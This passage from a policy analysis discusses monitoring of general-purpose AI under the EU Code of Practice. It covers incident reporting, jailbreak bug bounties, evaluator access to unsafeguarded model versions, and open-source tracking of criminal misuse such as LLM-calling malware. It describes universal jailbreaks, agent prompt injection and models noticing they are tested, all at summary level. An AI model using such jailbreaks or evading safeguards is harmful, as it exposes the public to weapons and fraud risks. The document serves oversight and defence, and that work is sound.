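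Privacy would probably be harder to protect in reports about chatbots than in reports about medicines. After an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, EMA issued instructions on which personal details companies must mask or leave out. A drug report still makes sense without the patient's name, but the main evidence in a chatbot report may be a long and intimate conversation. Removing everything that could identify the user might also remove what the developer needs to understand the failure.

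### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Several groups, mostly in the United States, have proposed something similar for AI. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining compulsory and voluntary reports. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub, probably run by the US standards institute NIST. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting and sets out what a government would have to decide: which events and details to report, who must or may report them, and who receives the information.

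Gailmard and colleagues give the most detailed of these plans. After surveying 11 reporting systems in medicine, transport, cybersecurity and other fields, they propose requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users and other businesses report anything else. Developers that report promptly would have some protection from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent. The model for this protection is the US aviation system, which protects pilots who report their own near misses. Gailmard and colleagues also want outside researchers to have access to the data. RADAR, an American academic project, identified some drug reactions faster than the regulator did alone.

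Voluntary reports are needed for the statistics as well as for finding new problems. A database of severe events alone would lack the ordinary complaints that make up most of cells b and d, so the PRR could compare one severe harm only with other severe harms. Critics could object that a public system would fill up with trivial complaints. Too many minor reports can bury the serious ones, so it is sensible for the compulsory part to start with severe events.

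Some people might also submit false reports. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which crowds coordinate to post hostile reviews. Campaigners or competitors could do the same to an unpopular model, and the example above shows that 26 extra reports can be enough to create a signal. Developers can check some reports against their logs, which drug companies can't do. The people running an independent database would need access to those logs, or they would have to trust the developer to say which complaints are genuine.

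Deciding who should run the system is also hard. Dai and colleagues accept that a developer could ignore the results of its own system or keep them private. An outside organisation would be more independent, but may not last. They cite UberCheats, a browser extension for auditing Uber that no longer exists. A public authority avoids both problems if it has enough money and staff, but it is uncertain whether the AI Office does.

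Whoever runs a voluntary reporting system will have to choose which reports to examine first. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used simulations to compare ways of choosing. Prioritizing the most severe risks helped with high-impact problems, particularly those reported by experts, but could neglect widespread problems reported by the public. The public might then report less, which would leave even less evidence of those problems.

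Collecting reports achieves little unless someone has to act on them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is connected to standard corrective actions. A signatory could make this connection without waiting for a shared database. For example, it could decide in advance that when a serious harm has at least three reports and a confidence interval above 1, a trained reviewer must read every report within two days. The risk team would then have to record its decision to reverse the update, investigate further or close the case.

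## Bug bounties and access for outside evaluators

Besides collecting reports of problems that users happen to encounter, a developer can ask outsiders to look for weaknesses, either by paying for what they find or by giving them special access to the model. Measure 3.5 of the Code mentions bounties only as an example of a monitoring method, but it requires access for independent external evaluators, with one exemption. The bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run are useful, but neither company could meet the access requirement with them.

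### Who tests what, and on whose terms

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay people who find specified kinds of flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a company's published rules on where to report a flaw, what testing the company permits and when the finder may publish. Evaluator access lets an independent group study the model itself, including versions that ordinary customers never see.

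| | Bug bounty | Vulnerability disclosure policy | Evaluator access under Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone, or applicants the company accepts | Anyone who finds a flaw | Independent evaluators, chosen by published criteria |
| What they test | A target the company sets | Usually software and websites | The model, for a particular systemic risk |
| Who pays | The company, for findings it accepts | Usually nobody | Access is free, but the company need not pay for the work |
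| Who may publish | Often nobody without the company's consent | The finder, usually after a delay | The evaluator, normally after 30 business days at most |

Bounties also differ in what they reward. OpenAI's security bounty covers weaknesses in its software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn that amount. According to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, researchers in the programme reached an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. Such findings are valuable evidence about the risk of theft, but they reveal little about what the model does for its users.

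OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* describes a separate programme that accepts reports of abuse risks that do not qualify as security flaws. Many of these risks concern agents, for instance when text planted by an attacker takes control of a user's agent. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the tester must reproduce such behaviour at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes but also some real dangers. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who tried it on 1,000 users' agents would succeed about 100 times. A signatory with a similar rule should still send rejected reports to its risk team.

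OpenAI's public bounty programme for safety issues excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. The company instead runs private bounties for certain kinds of jailbreak, mainly those involving biological weapons.

### Bounties on biological misuse

Both companies' biological bounties target "universal" jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many harmful questions. Someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is less worrying.

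Anthropic has published the most about bug bounty results. In an early round, it challenged testers to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. The model was protected by a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the challenge over two months. Nobody got the model to answer all ten, despite a $15,000 reward, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

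A larger challenge in February 2025 involved 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

Anthropic has since moved to programmes for selected testers. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The current programme pays up to $35,000 but covers only biological questions (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026), so Anthropic needs other evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

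OpenAI's bounties have followed a similar course, starting with its ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, *Bio bug bounty*) and moving on to GPT-5 in autumn 2025. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The next, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), set five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

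Rising rewards could mean that weaknesses have become harder to find, or just that the companies want more people to look. Neither OpenAI's July announcement nor Anthropic's current programme page gives any results. Participants in both programmes must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public depends largely on the companies to disclose successful attacks.

### What a bounty can and cannot show

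A successful bug bounty entry proves that a particular version of the model had a weakness in a particular product. The developer can fix the weakness, and should also check whether its risk assessment relied too heavily on the safeguard that failed.

A bug bounty entry does not show whether anyone else has used the weakness it reports. To find out, the developer has to search whatever logs it still has for the same technique. Since 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums. These reports are closer to evidence of misuse because the technique is already circulating.

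An unsuccessful bounty is harder to interpret. All 183 participants in Anthropic's early round failed, but if each had had an independent 1.6% chance of success, there would still have been a 5% probability of all of them failing. The result is therefore compatible with about 160 successes among 10,000 people of similar skill and persistence. The participants also spent only about 16 hours each on average, whereas a determined attacker could spend months.

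Bounties of this kind test a model's safeguards more than its abilities. Anthropic's judges grade answers for detail and accuracy, but a good answer does not establish that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. A fixed list of questions also can't reveal harms that its writers didn't anticipate, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on the model.

Anthropic's current programme is partly meant to test whether the company's own monitoring detects the attacks. Testers produce harmful traffic that the company knows about, so it can calculate what share its software catches. This share is very hard to measure in ordinary use, where nobody knows how many harmful conversations the software has missed.

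### What evaluators are entitled to

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a released model makes cyberattacks easier, but the model refuses to write attack code. The group cannot tell from the refusal whether the model could write the code if its safeguards were bypassed, though an attacker who found a jailbreak would soon find out.

Measure 3.5 addresses this problem by entitling evaluators to more than a customer gets. According to Samwald and colleagues, they must have access to:

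- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question, which for cyber offence might be one with access to a command line;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought where available.

The least restricted version is often a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful instructions. If a company has no such model, it must provide whichever version has the fewest safeguards. The university group can compare this version with the released one to estimate how much of the model's safety depends on the safeguards. The chains of thought may show whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The company has to make a similar comparison in its Model Report, so the evaluators' results provide a check on its figures.

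The company may provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's parameters. It can therefore keep a dangerous version in a secure room and have evaluators test it there. But the access must be "adequate", and an API limited to a few requests an hour would not be adequate for tests that need thousands of requests.

The access must also be free, which most naturally means free of charge. Measure 3.5 does not entitle evaluators to anything else, whereas outside evaluators who take part in the full risk assessment are also entitled to information, computing resources, engineering support and enough time, with 20 business days given as suitable for most tests. A small university group might get free access to the model and still be unable to afford the staff to test it. The company could pay the group a fee, but a group that relied on such fees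 for most of its income would not count as independent under the Code.

#### Choosing the evaluators

Signatories must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. This prevents a company from quietly inviting only testers it expects to be lenient, though it could still write criteria that few critics would meet.

An application form for a bounty does not meet this requirement. OpenAI asks applicants to its biological bounty for their name, affiliation and experience, but applicants cannot learn from those headings what experience is enough. Anthropic's help pages also list an External Researcher Access Program. To satisfy Measure 3.5, such a programme would have to offer chains of thought and the least restricted version of the model, not just free use of the ordinary API. The AI Office's information requests of August 2026 covered independent external evaluation, so the Office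 may already know which signatories have such arrangements.

#### Using and publishing the results

A company may look at the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It may not train its models on their tests without express permission, even to make a model safer. This keeps the tests useful, since a model that has learned the answers to particular questions may do well on them without being safer in general.

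Evaluators must follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. In effect, a signatory that must give access needs a disclosure policy that covers more than faulty software. The policy must specify that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of a finding.

The company may take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would clearly qualify until the company had fixed it. The Code sets no maximum for these cases and does not specify who decides, so the most serious findings could stay secret longest. A sensible compromise would let the evaluators announce within the 30 days that they had defeated the safeguards, with only the method held back.

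The terms of Anthropic's bug bounty programme fall short of what Measure 3.5 requires for evaluators, both on publication and on the model versions available. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem, and they test the model with its safeguards in place. They also agree that Anthropic may use their submissions for model development indefinitely. This does not breach the Code, because a bounty is a different arrangement, but the company cannot count its bounty participants towards its duty under the measure.

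### How many evaluators are enough

The Code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators but gives no figure. It allows the number to differ between the released version, the chains of thought and the least restricted version. This flexibility makes sense because each group with access to a model without safeguards is another place from which an intruder could steal or misuse it.

The number of evaluators should depend partly on the risks, since an evaluator that tests only for cyberattacks provides no evidence about biological weapons. Unless the exemption applies, a company should have at least one qualified evaluator for each of the four specified risks. One evaluator could cover several risks if it has the expertise.

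A single evaluator per risk is still a weak check. If any one group has a 40% chance of noticing a particular dangerous ability, the chance that at least one notices it is 78% with three independent groups and 92% with five. But the fifth group would add very little if all five used the same published tests. A company with three evaluators who use different methods may well have a better claim to an "adequate number" than one with ten who all run the same benchmark.

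Qualified evaluators may be scarce. The Code excuses a company from outside testing in the full risk assessment if it searches early, finds no one suitable, and allows for the added uncertainty. Measure 3.5 has no such exception, but a company that has published its criteria and received no good applications could reasonably argue that it has done what it can. That argument would be weak if its criteria or security rules had kept applicants away.

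### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory need not give evaluators access for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". This exemption is reasonable, since a company selling a smaller, weaker version of a model that evaluators have already studied would gain little from repeating the evaluation.

To qualify as a reference, a model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and its Model Report must have been delivered to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also qualify, even though it was never assessed under the Code. In either case, the company must know the model's design well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

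The newest flagship models score higher on the relevant benchmarks, so they will rarely benefit from the older models' special treatment. Cheaper models might benefit, and some of them have the most users.

The comparison leaves some room for scores to rise gradually across models. A new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than those of the reference model, but the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. If it compares each new model with the previous one and disregards a 2% increase every time, the score after ten models is about 22% higher than at the start. The Code limits this by requiring each reference model to have completed its own risk assessment, but a similarly safe model is exempt from outside testing in that assessment too. The text does not clearly rule out using such a model as the next reference. If this is allowed, a company could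 release a series of models without having outside evaluators examine any after the first. It would be safer to compare every model with the last one that outsiders tested.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example after a serious incident reveals a danger the company had missed. The company then has up to six months to find another reference model or start meeting the duties it had skipped. Its other duties still apply in the meantime, but evaluators might go that long without special access to a model that the company considered safe only because it resembled the one that lost its status.

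A company that uses the exemption must justify it in the Model Report, but it need not publish a summary of that report if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Outsiders who see no call for evaluators may therefore be unable to tell whether the company is exempt or has neglected its duty, and only the AI Office can check.

### Microsoft's case for bounties instead of deep access

While experts were drafting the Code, industry asked for more freedom over how to use outside testers. Two position papers in the German parliament's lobby register make this case in detail. The papers do not name an author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent them to the German economy ministry in February and April 2025. Its parent company, Microsoft, later signed the Code.

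In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to a draft requirement to give evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that developers normally gave access only to selected testers under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise other approaches after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

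The April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, went further and asked for outside assessment to be optional. Microsoft pointed out that the AI Act allows internal or external testing, that few experts could do such assessments, and that the field had no settled standards for judging those experts. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks that the company lacked the expertise to assess, and the company could find qualified assessors.

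The final text lies between the draft and these requests. The word "non-restrictive" is gone, and Measure 3.5 no longer provides for engineering support or computing budgets. The exemption for similarly safe models resembles Microsoft's condition about additional risks, although other companies may have asked for the same. But companies must still provide access, even if they have good testers of their own.

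Microsoft's point about scarce expertise is fair, and bounties have an advantage here because they can involve many more people. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge drew 339 participants with varied approaches, and no company is likely to give that many outsiders a model without safeguards. Microsoft's argument for replacing deep access with bounties is much weaker. Bounty participants answer a question the company has chosen about a model with its safeguards on, whereas an evaluator with deep access can choose the question and find out what the model would do if the safeguards failed.

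Companies that sell bounty services have overstated what the Code requires. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer conclude from the Code that bounties are "no longer optional" for advanced AI. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bounties for AI developers, including Anthropic. Their conclusion is roughly right for security bounties but wrong for bounties on a model's behaviour.

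### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can look like misuse. A researcher who asks hundreds of questions about pathogens may break the company's terms of use, lose her account or receive a letter from its lawyers.

Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account or slowing down access. In return, the evaluators must follow the disclosure procedure and must not:

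- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately use their access in ways that put the public at significant risk;
- use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others.

These conditions are sensible, but the one on public safety could cause disputes. A company might claim that merely obtaining dangerous information from the model posed a significant risk, even if that was the purpose of the test. Before testing starts, the evaluator and the company should agree on which questions the evaluator may ask and how she will store the answers.

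It is also unclear whom the promise protects. It appears in the passage about evaluators the company has selected, so it most naturally applies to them. A student who finds a dangerous behaviour through an ordinary account may have no protection. The promise binds only the signatory, so a cloud company that hosts the same model could still close an evaluator's account, and a prosecutor could still bring charges under national law.

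Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomes the requirement for external evaluations and asks for later versions of the Code to strengthen protection with "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators". A safe harbour guarantees that people who follow set rules will not face legal action or other penalties.

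A broad safe harbour could give attackers an excuse, since anyone caught asking about nerve agents could claim to be doing research. This risk is manageable if protection depends on conduct that a company can check, such as registering before testing, using a designated account and reporting findings promptly. Anthropic already gives its bounty participants separate access to the model for authorised testing only, which helps it distinguish them from attackers.

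A signatory could extend the promise in Measure 3.5 to anyone who follows its disclosure policy, and apply the 30-day limit to its bounties as well, without waiting for a new version of the Code. Testers would then have less reason to keep quiet about problems they find, or to post them anonymously on a forum before the signatory can fix them.

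## Forums, social media, code repositories and incident databases

People who misuse a model often leave traces in public. Criminals advertise tools on forums, security companies publish analyses of malware, and journalists report deaths and frauds. Open-source intelligence is the collection and analysis of such public information. It can show what happened after a conversation ended, which a developer's logs cannot. The main difficulty is attribution, or working out which model, if any, produced what an analyst has found.

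### From a forum post to a finding

Suppose a seller on a criminal forum advertises a chatbot that will write any scam. An analyst at a signatory could turn the post into evidence in six steps:

1. Choose where to look. Criminal forums suit the risk of cyber offence. For loss of control, programmers' fault reports in public code repositories are more promising.
2. Collect. The analyst saves the post with its date and address, because forum threads may change, move or disappear, as *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) warns.
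3. Filter. Software removes most of the irrelevant material, and people read some of the rest.
4. Attribute. The analyst looks for signs of which model the chatbot runs on.
5. Corroborate. A sample of the chatbot's answers or a victim's report would be independent support. Ten news articles that repeat one press release are still one source.
6. Grade confidence. Each claim needs its own grade: that the chatbot exists, that it runs on the company's model, and that it has harmed someone.

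In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) discarded most of the threads their forum search returned. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", which produced 808,526 threads. Removing those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, left 97,895. They then used a language model to pick out 2,603 threads that seemed to be about writing code with AI.

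About 80% of the selected threads were relevant. But the model almost always failed at finer distinctions, such as whether people were using the tools or only talking about them, which a signatory would care about.

The researchers also read 600 threads sampled at random or by topic. They found uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection, even though these were more common than the uses it included. A signatory that searches only for the misuse it expects could also miss common uses, so its analysts should read some posts at random.

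### Boasting and silence on criminal forums

Sellers of AI tools for crime exaggerate what their products can do. Hughes and colleagues found many advertisements for "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built or retrained for crime, but no significant evidence that buyers had succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one much-reported product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model that anyone could use in the same way.

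Google's investigators found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom AI tool for producing malware and phishing messages, combined Gemini and other commercial models with open-source software, according to @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026). An analyst who believed the advertisement would have looked for a new model that did not exist and missed that several existing developers had customers to investigate.

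A lack of forum posts about a type of misuse can also mislead. In forum data up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software vulnerability. Five months later, Google reported that criminals had very probably done so. Both findings can be true, because they cover different periods and a criminal with a working method has good reason to keep it private. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective users may not post their results, but they would have expected more boasting if the gains had been large.

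Forum posts are better evidence of which models criminals want, and which safeguards frustrate them, than of the most serious attacks. From late 2024, users increasingly complained that jailbreaks for the main commercial chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. A developer could use these complaints to check whether its safeguards work outside its own tests.

### Malware and code repositories

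Malware that calls a language model has to contain instructions for reaching it, which can be excellent evidence. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. The researchers looked for prompts written into the code and for API keys, whose format often identifies the company that issued them. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

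Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most of these files were harmless. They contained leaked keys, and only some had links to real malware. The best-known discovery, a program called MalTerminal, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there was no evidence that it was used in an attack, so it could have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

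The key search covered keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Delamotte in *LLM Malware In the Wild*, so it could miss malware that used another developer's key or a model running on the attacker's own computer. The search for prompts could find such malware only if its code contained recognisable prompts.

When a developer receives one of its own keys, it can identify the account, examine the logs and cancel the key. But the account holder may be a victim of theft. Google found an exposed server where attackers were managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

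Malware can also reveal misuse that a company's classifiers would probably miss. HONESTCUE, which Google discovered in September 2025, requests code from Gemini and uses it to install further malware. @IT notes that the prompts look harmless in isolation. Google could recognise their purpose because it had the program that sent them. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that nobody had linked HONESTCUE to a particular attack, so it was better evidence of an attacker's intentions than of any effect.

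Code repositories can show how people extend a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a public add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code. The add-on supplies the model with more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases to help it analyse code like an expert. A pre-release test could miss this kind of change in affordances, and Anthropic could repeat its tests with the add-on installed. The repository alone does not show whether the add-on's users are attackers or security professionals trying to fix the same flaws.

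These findings go out of date quickly. In early September 2026, Help Net Security reported that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By mid-November, Google had identified its first case of attackers fully automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. A signatory that reviewed such reports only when it updated its Model Report could rely on the older conclusion for months.

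### Social media, official reports and research papers

Social media can show the effects of manipulation, but these are often hard to connect to a model. Google found videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that imitated the voices of real journalists. It suspected AI voice cloning but did not name a tool. In other cases, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw people asking for help with propaganda but could not find the resulting content online.

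Police reports can supply the missing evidence of harm, but investigators seldom publish their files while a case is open. A developer will often learn more from official warnings or from court documents, which may quote the user's conversation with the model. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported on LameHug, malware that queries a language model while it runs. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* explains that the malware arrived as an email attachment disguised as an AI image generator. Such a warning gives a developer a confirmed delivery method and a file to examine, which a news story about "AI hackers" usually does not.

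Research papers are most useful when they study what people actually do. Hughes and colleagues found only three earlier studies of criminal AI use that drew on data from forums, while many other papers presented theory, retold security companies' case studies or tested models in a laboratory. One of the three, from 2023, examined 212 illicit services and traced them to eight underlying models or services. With so few underlying systems, a developer could probably learn a lot by buying access to a few suspicious products and testing what they run on, if its lawyers approve.

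### Two incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, with the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
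|---|---|---|
| How entries get in | People submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors review them | Software collects groups of news articles, and language models classify them |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) |
| Main problem for counting | One entry may cover many events | Articles published more than four days apart may become separate entries |
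| How often the entry identifies the model | No figure in the comparison | No figure in the comparison |

The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but it may count some events more than once. For example, if a death is in the news in March and again in June, when the family sues, the monitor could record it twice. The AI Incident Database avoids some duplicates through human editing, but it depends on a small group of people. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors.

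Mengesha and colleagues also show that a simple count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three combined many cases. The software's estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, and nearly all of that increase must come from the combined entries. A signatory could use the same data to report a sixfold rise or one of at least 5,000-fold, and neither figure would measure the real trend.

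#### Companies rather than models

Research on these databases usually identifies the companies involved. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the organisations most often named as deployers in the AI Incident Database, including Tesla (39 incidents) and Facebook (36). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the provider and deployer of the AI system, but its main analysis leaves out the company that supplied any underlying general-purpose model. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but does not record the provider or deployer.

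Incident database entries may not name the model involved, which is a serious limitation for a signatory. If a bank's chatbot gives disastrous advice, for example, the entry may name only the bank. The signatory should therefore search for its business customers' products as well as its own, though it can do so only for the customers it knows about. An entry that mentions "ChatGPT" is more helpful to OpenAI, but the company would still have to work out the version from the date and its own records.

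#### Events that reach English-language news

Before an event becomes an entry in an incident database, somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who will publish it. The database's maintainers must then find the report and accept it. A shocking answer from an American chatbot passes these stages easily when a screenshot of it spreads online. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the harm may never be recorded.

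*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all of them from English-language outlets, though some contributors use translation software to find reports in other languages. This leaves a large gap for a company monitoring the EU market. An AI-assisted manipulation campaign in Slovenian or Maltese might influence a national election without appearing in the database, so a signatory with many users in a country should search that country's news in its own language.

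Slow harms are also under-represented. Unlike a suicide or a lawsuit, growing emotional dependence on a chatbot may have no specific date and no news coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that none of its incidents includes a child's own account, because a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform reported each one.

The bias can also change over time. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while familiar failures stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting is now much the stronger effect in the AI Incident Database. If so, the number of reported incidents could stay flat while the number of actual incidents rises.

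### Which model produced it

Two cases in Google's May 2026 report show how much the evidence for attribution can vary. In the first, criminals had a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass two-factor authentication. Google had "high confidence" that they had used an AI model, because the script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. But many models produce scripts with these features, so they do not show which model was used. Google said only that it did not believe the model was Gemini. It has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it.

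The other case was PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. Its code sends requests to "gemini-2.5-flash-lite", a name that identifies both the developer and the version. An analyst should therefore grade the claim that AI was involved separately from the claim that a particular model was involved. The scam chatbot's style might justify high confidence in the first claim and almost none in the second.

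Some incidents involve several models. Help Net Security describes an espionage group, linked by Google to China, that used a switching tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. The automated attack system that Google reported in November also used multiple models. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* links that system to activity against French websites. In such a case, three developers might each have contributed to one European incident.

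#### A scam script and five models

Suppose an analyst visits a public website and finds a script for persuading people to move their savings. An AI model apparently wrote it, and five models, A to E, could have done so. With no other evidence, the analyst gives each a 20% chance of having written it.

The website's metadata shows that the script appeared in March, before E's developer released E in April. Ruling out E raises the chance for each of the others to 25%. The analyst did not find the original file, which might also have contained the name of the software that created it. Pasting text into a web page usually removes such details, and people can forge them.

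A's developer watermarks A's text. Suppose its detector recognises 90% of A's unedited texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts. A positive result would raise the probability that A wrote the script from 25% to about 97%, and a negative result would lower it to about 3%. But a scammer may have translated or reworded the script, which can destroy the watermark. If the detector recognises only 20% of A's reworded texts, a negative result would lower the probability only from 25% to about 21%.

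If A wrote only a tiny share of the text on the web, scanning it all with this detector would produce mostly false alarms, as happens with classifiers that look for rare misuse.

Matching the script against logs can provide the strongest evidence. If B's developer finds the same long passage in an answer B gave two days before the script appeared, B almost certainly produced it. The passage has to be in B's answer and not only in the user's prompt, because people also paste scam messages into chatbots to ask whether they are genuine.

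Finding no match is harder to interpret. Suppose D is an open-weight model with no central logs, and the developers of A, B and C search and find nothing. Leaving the watermark aside, if each search would find 80% of the scripts its model had written, the probability that D was the source rises from 25% to about 63%. If the developers delete chats quickly and some customers forbid storage, each search might find only 40%, and the probability would be about 36%, which is too low to blame D.

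A developer could improve its chances of recognising copies of its model's answers by keeping short numerical fingerprints of them after deleting the text. An exact copy would still match, but changing a few words could prevent a simple fingerprint from matching. Fingerprints linked to accounts would remain personal data.

#### How sure a signatory has to be

To report a serious incident under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a signatory need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm. The measure gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether a 25% chance would count. A signatory that always waited for a match in its logs before reporting would be applying too high a standard, especially if it deletes most of those logs after 30 days.

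For other purposes, the exact model may not matter. Measure 7.6 includes serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model" among the grounds for updating a Model Report. If A, B and C have similar abilities and safeguards, a confirmed case of fraud using B should lead the developers of A and C to check their own assumptions. Developers should also heed an incident when they cannot prove that their own model was involved, although that lack of proof is a reasonable answer to an accusation.

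### Why open-weight models depend on these sources

The developer of an open-weight model has no usage logs for downloaded copies and cannot revoke access to them. It may never learn of misuse unless evidence appears in public or somebody reports it.

Hughes and colleagues found that as jailbreaks for commercial chatbots became less reliable, forum users turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models that run offline. These models don't change, so a working jailbreak keeps working. Users also complained that the models were slower, less capable and expensive to run. Most of those complaints were posted before 2026, and newer open-weight models may be more useful to criminals.

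The developer of an open-weight model should also watch the sites where people share modified versions. If someone publishes a version under a new name, the developer can compare its parameters with the original's to establish where it came from. The developer can then test the modified version for dangerous abilities. Forum posts and malware offer some evidence of whether anyone is using those abilities.

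An open-weight model's parameters also help with attribution, because an analyst can use them to calculate, without anyone's logs, how likely the model is to produce a particular text. This might help attribute a long, unedited script, but a short or reworded one could fit several models equally well.

A company that hosts a model may hold records that the model's developer lacks, and so may be able to identify an account when the developer can't. For example, the LameHug sample that Splunk analysed used an interface from Hugging Face, which hosts many developers' models, to generate the images that made its disguise convincing.

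### Privacy and access to platforms

The GDPR also applies when a developer copies public posts, since a username may identify someone and a victim of an incident may describe their health or finances. As with its own logs, the developer needs a legal basis and should not keep copies of whole forums in case they become useful. To track a new jailbreak, it usually needs the technique, the date and the model, but not the poster's name.

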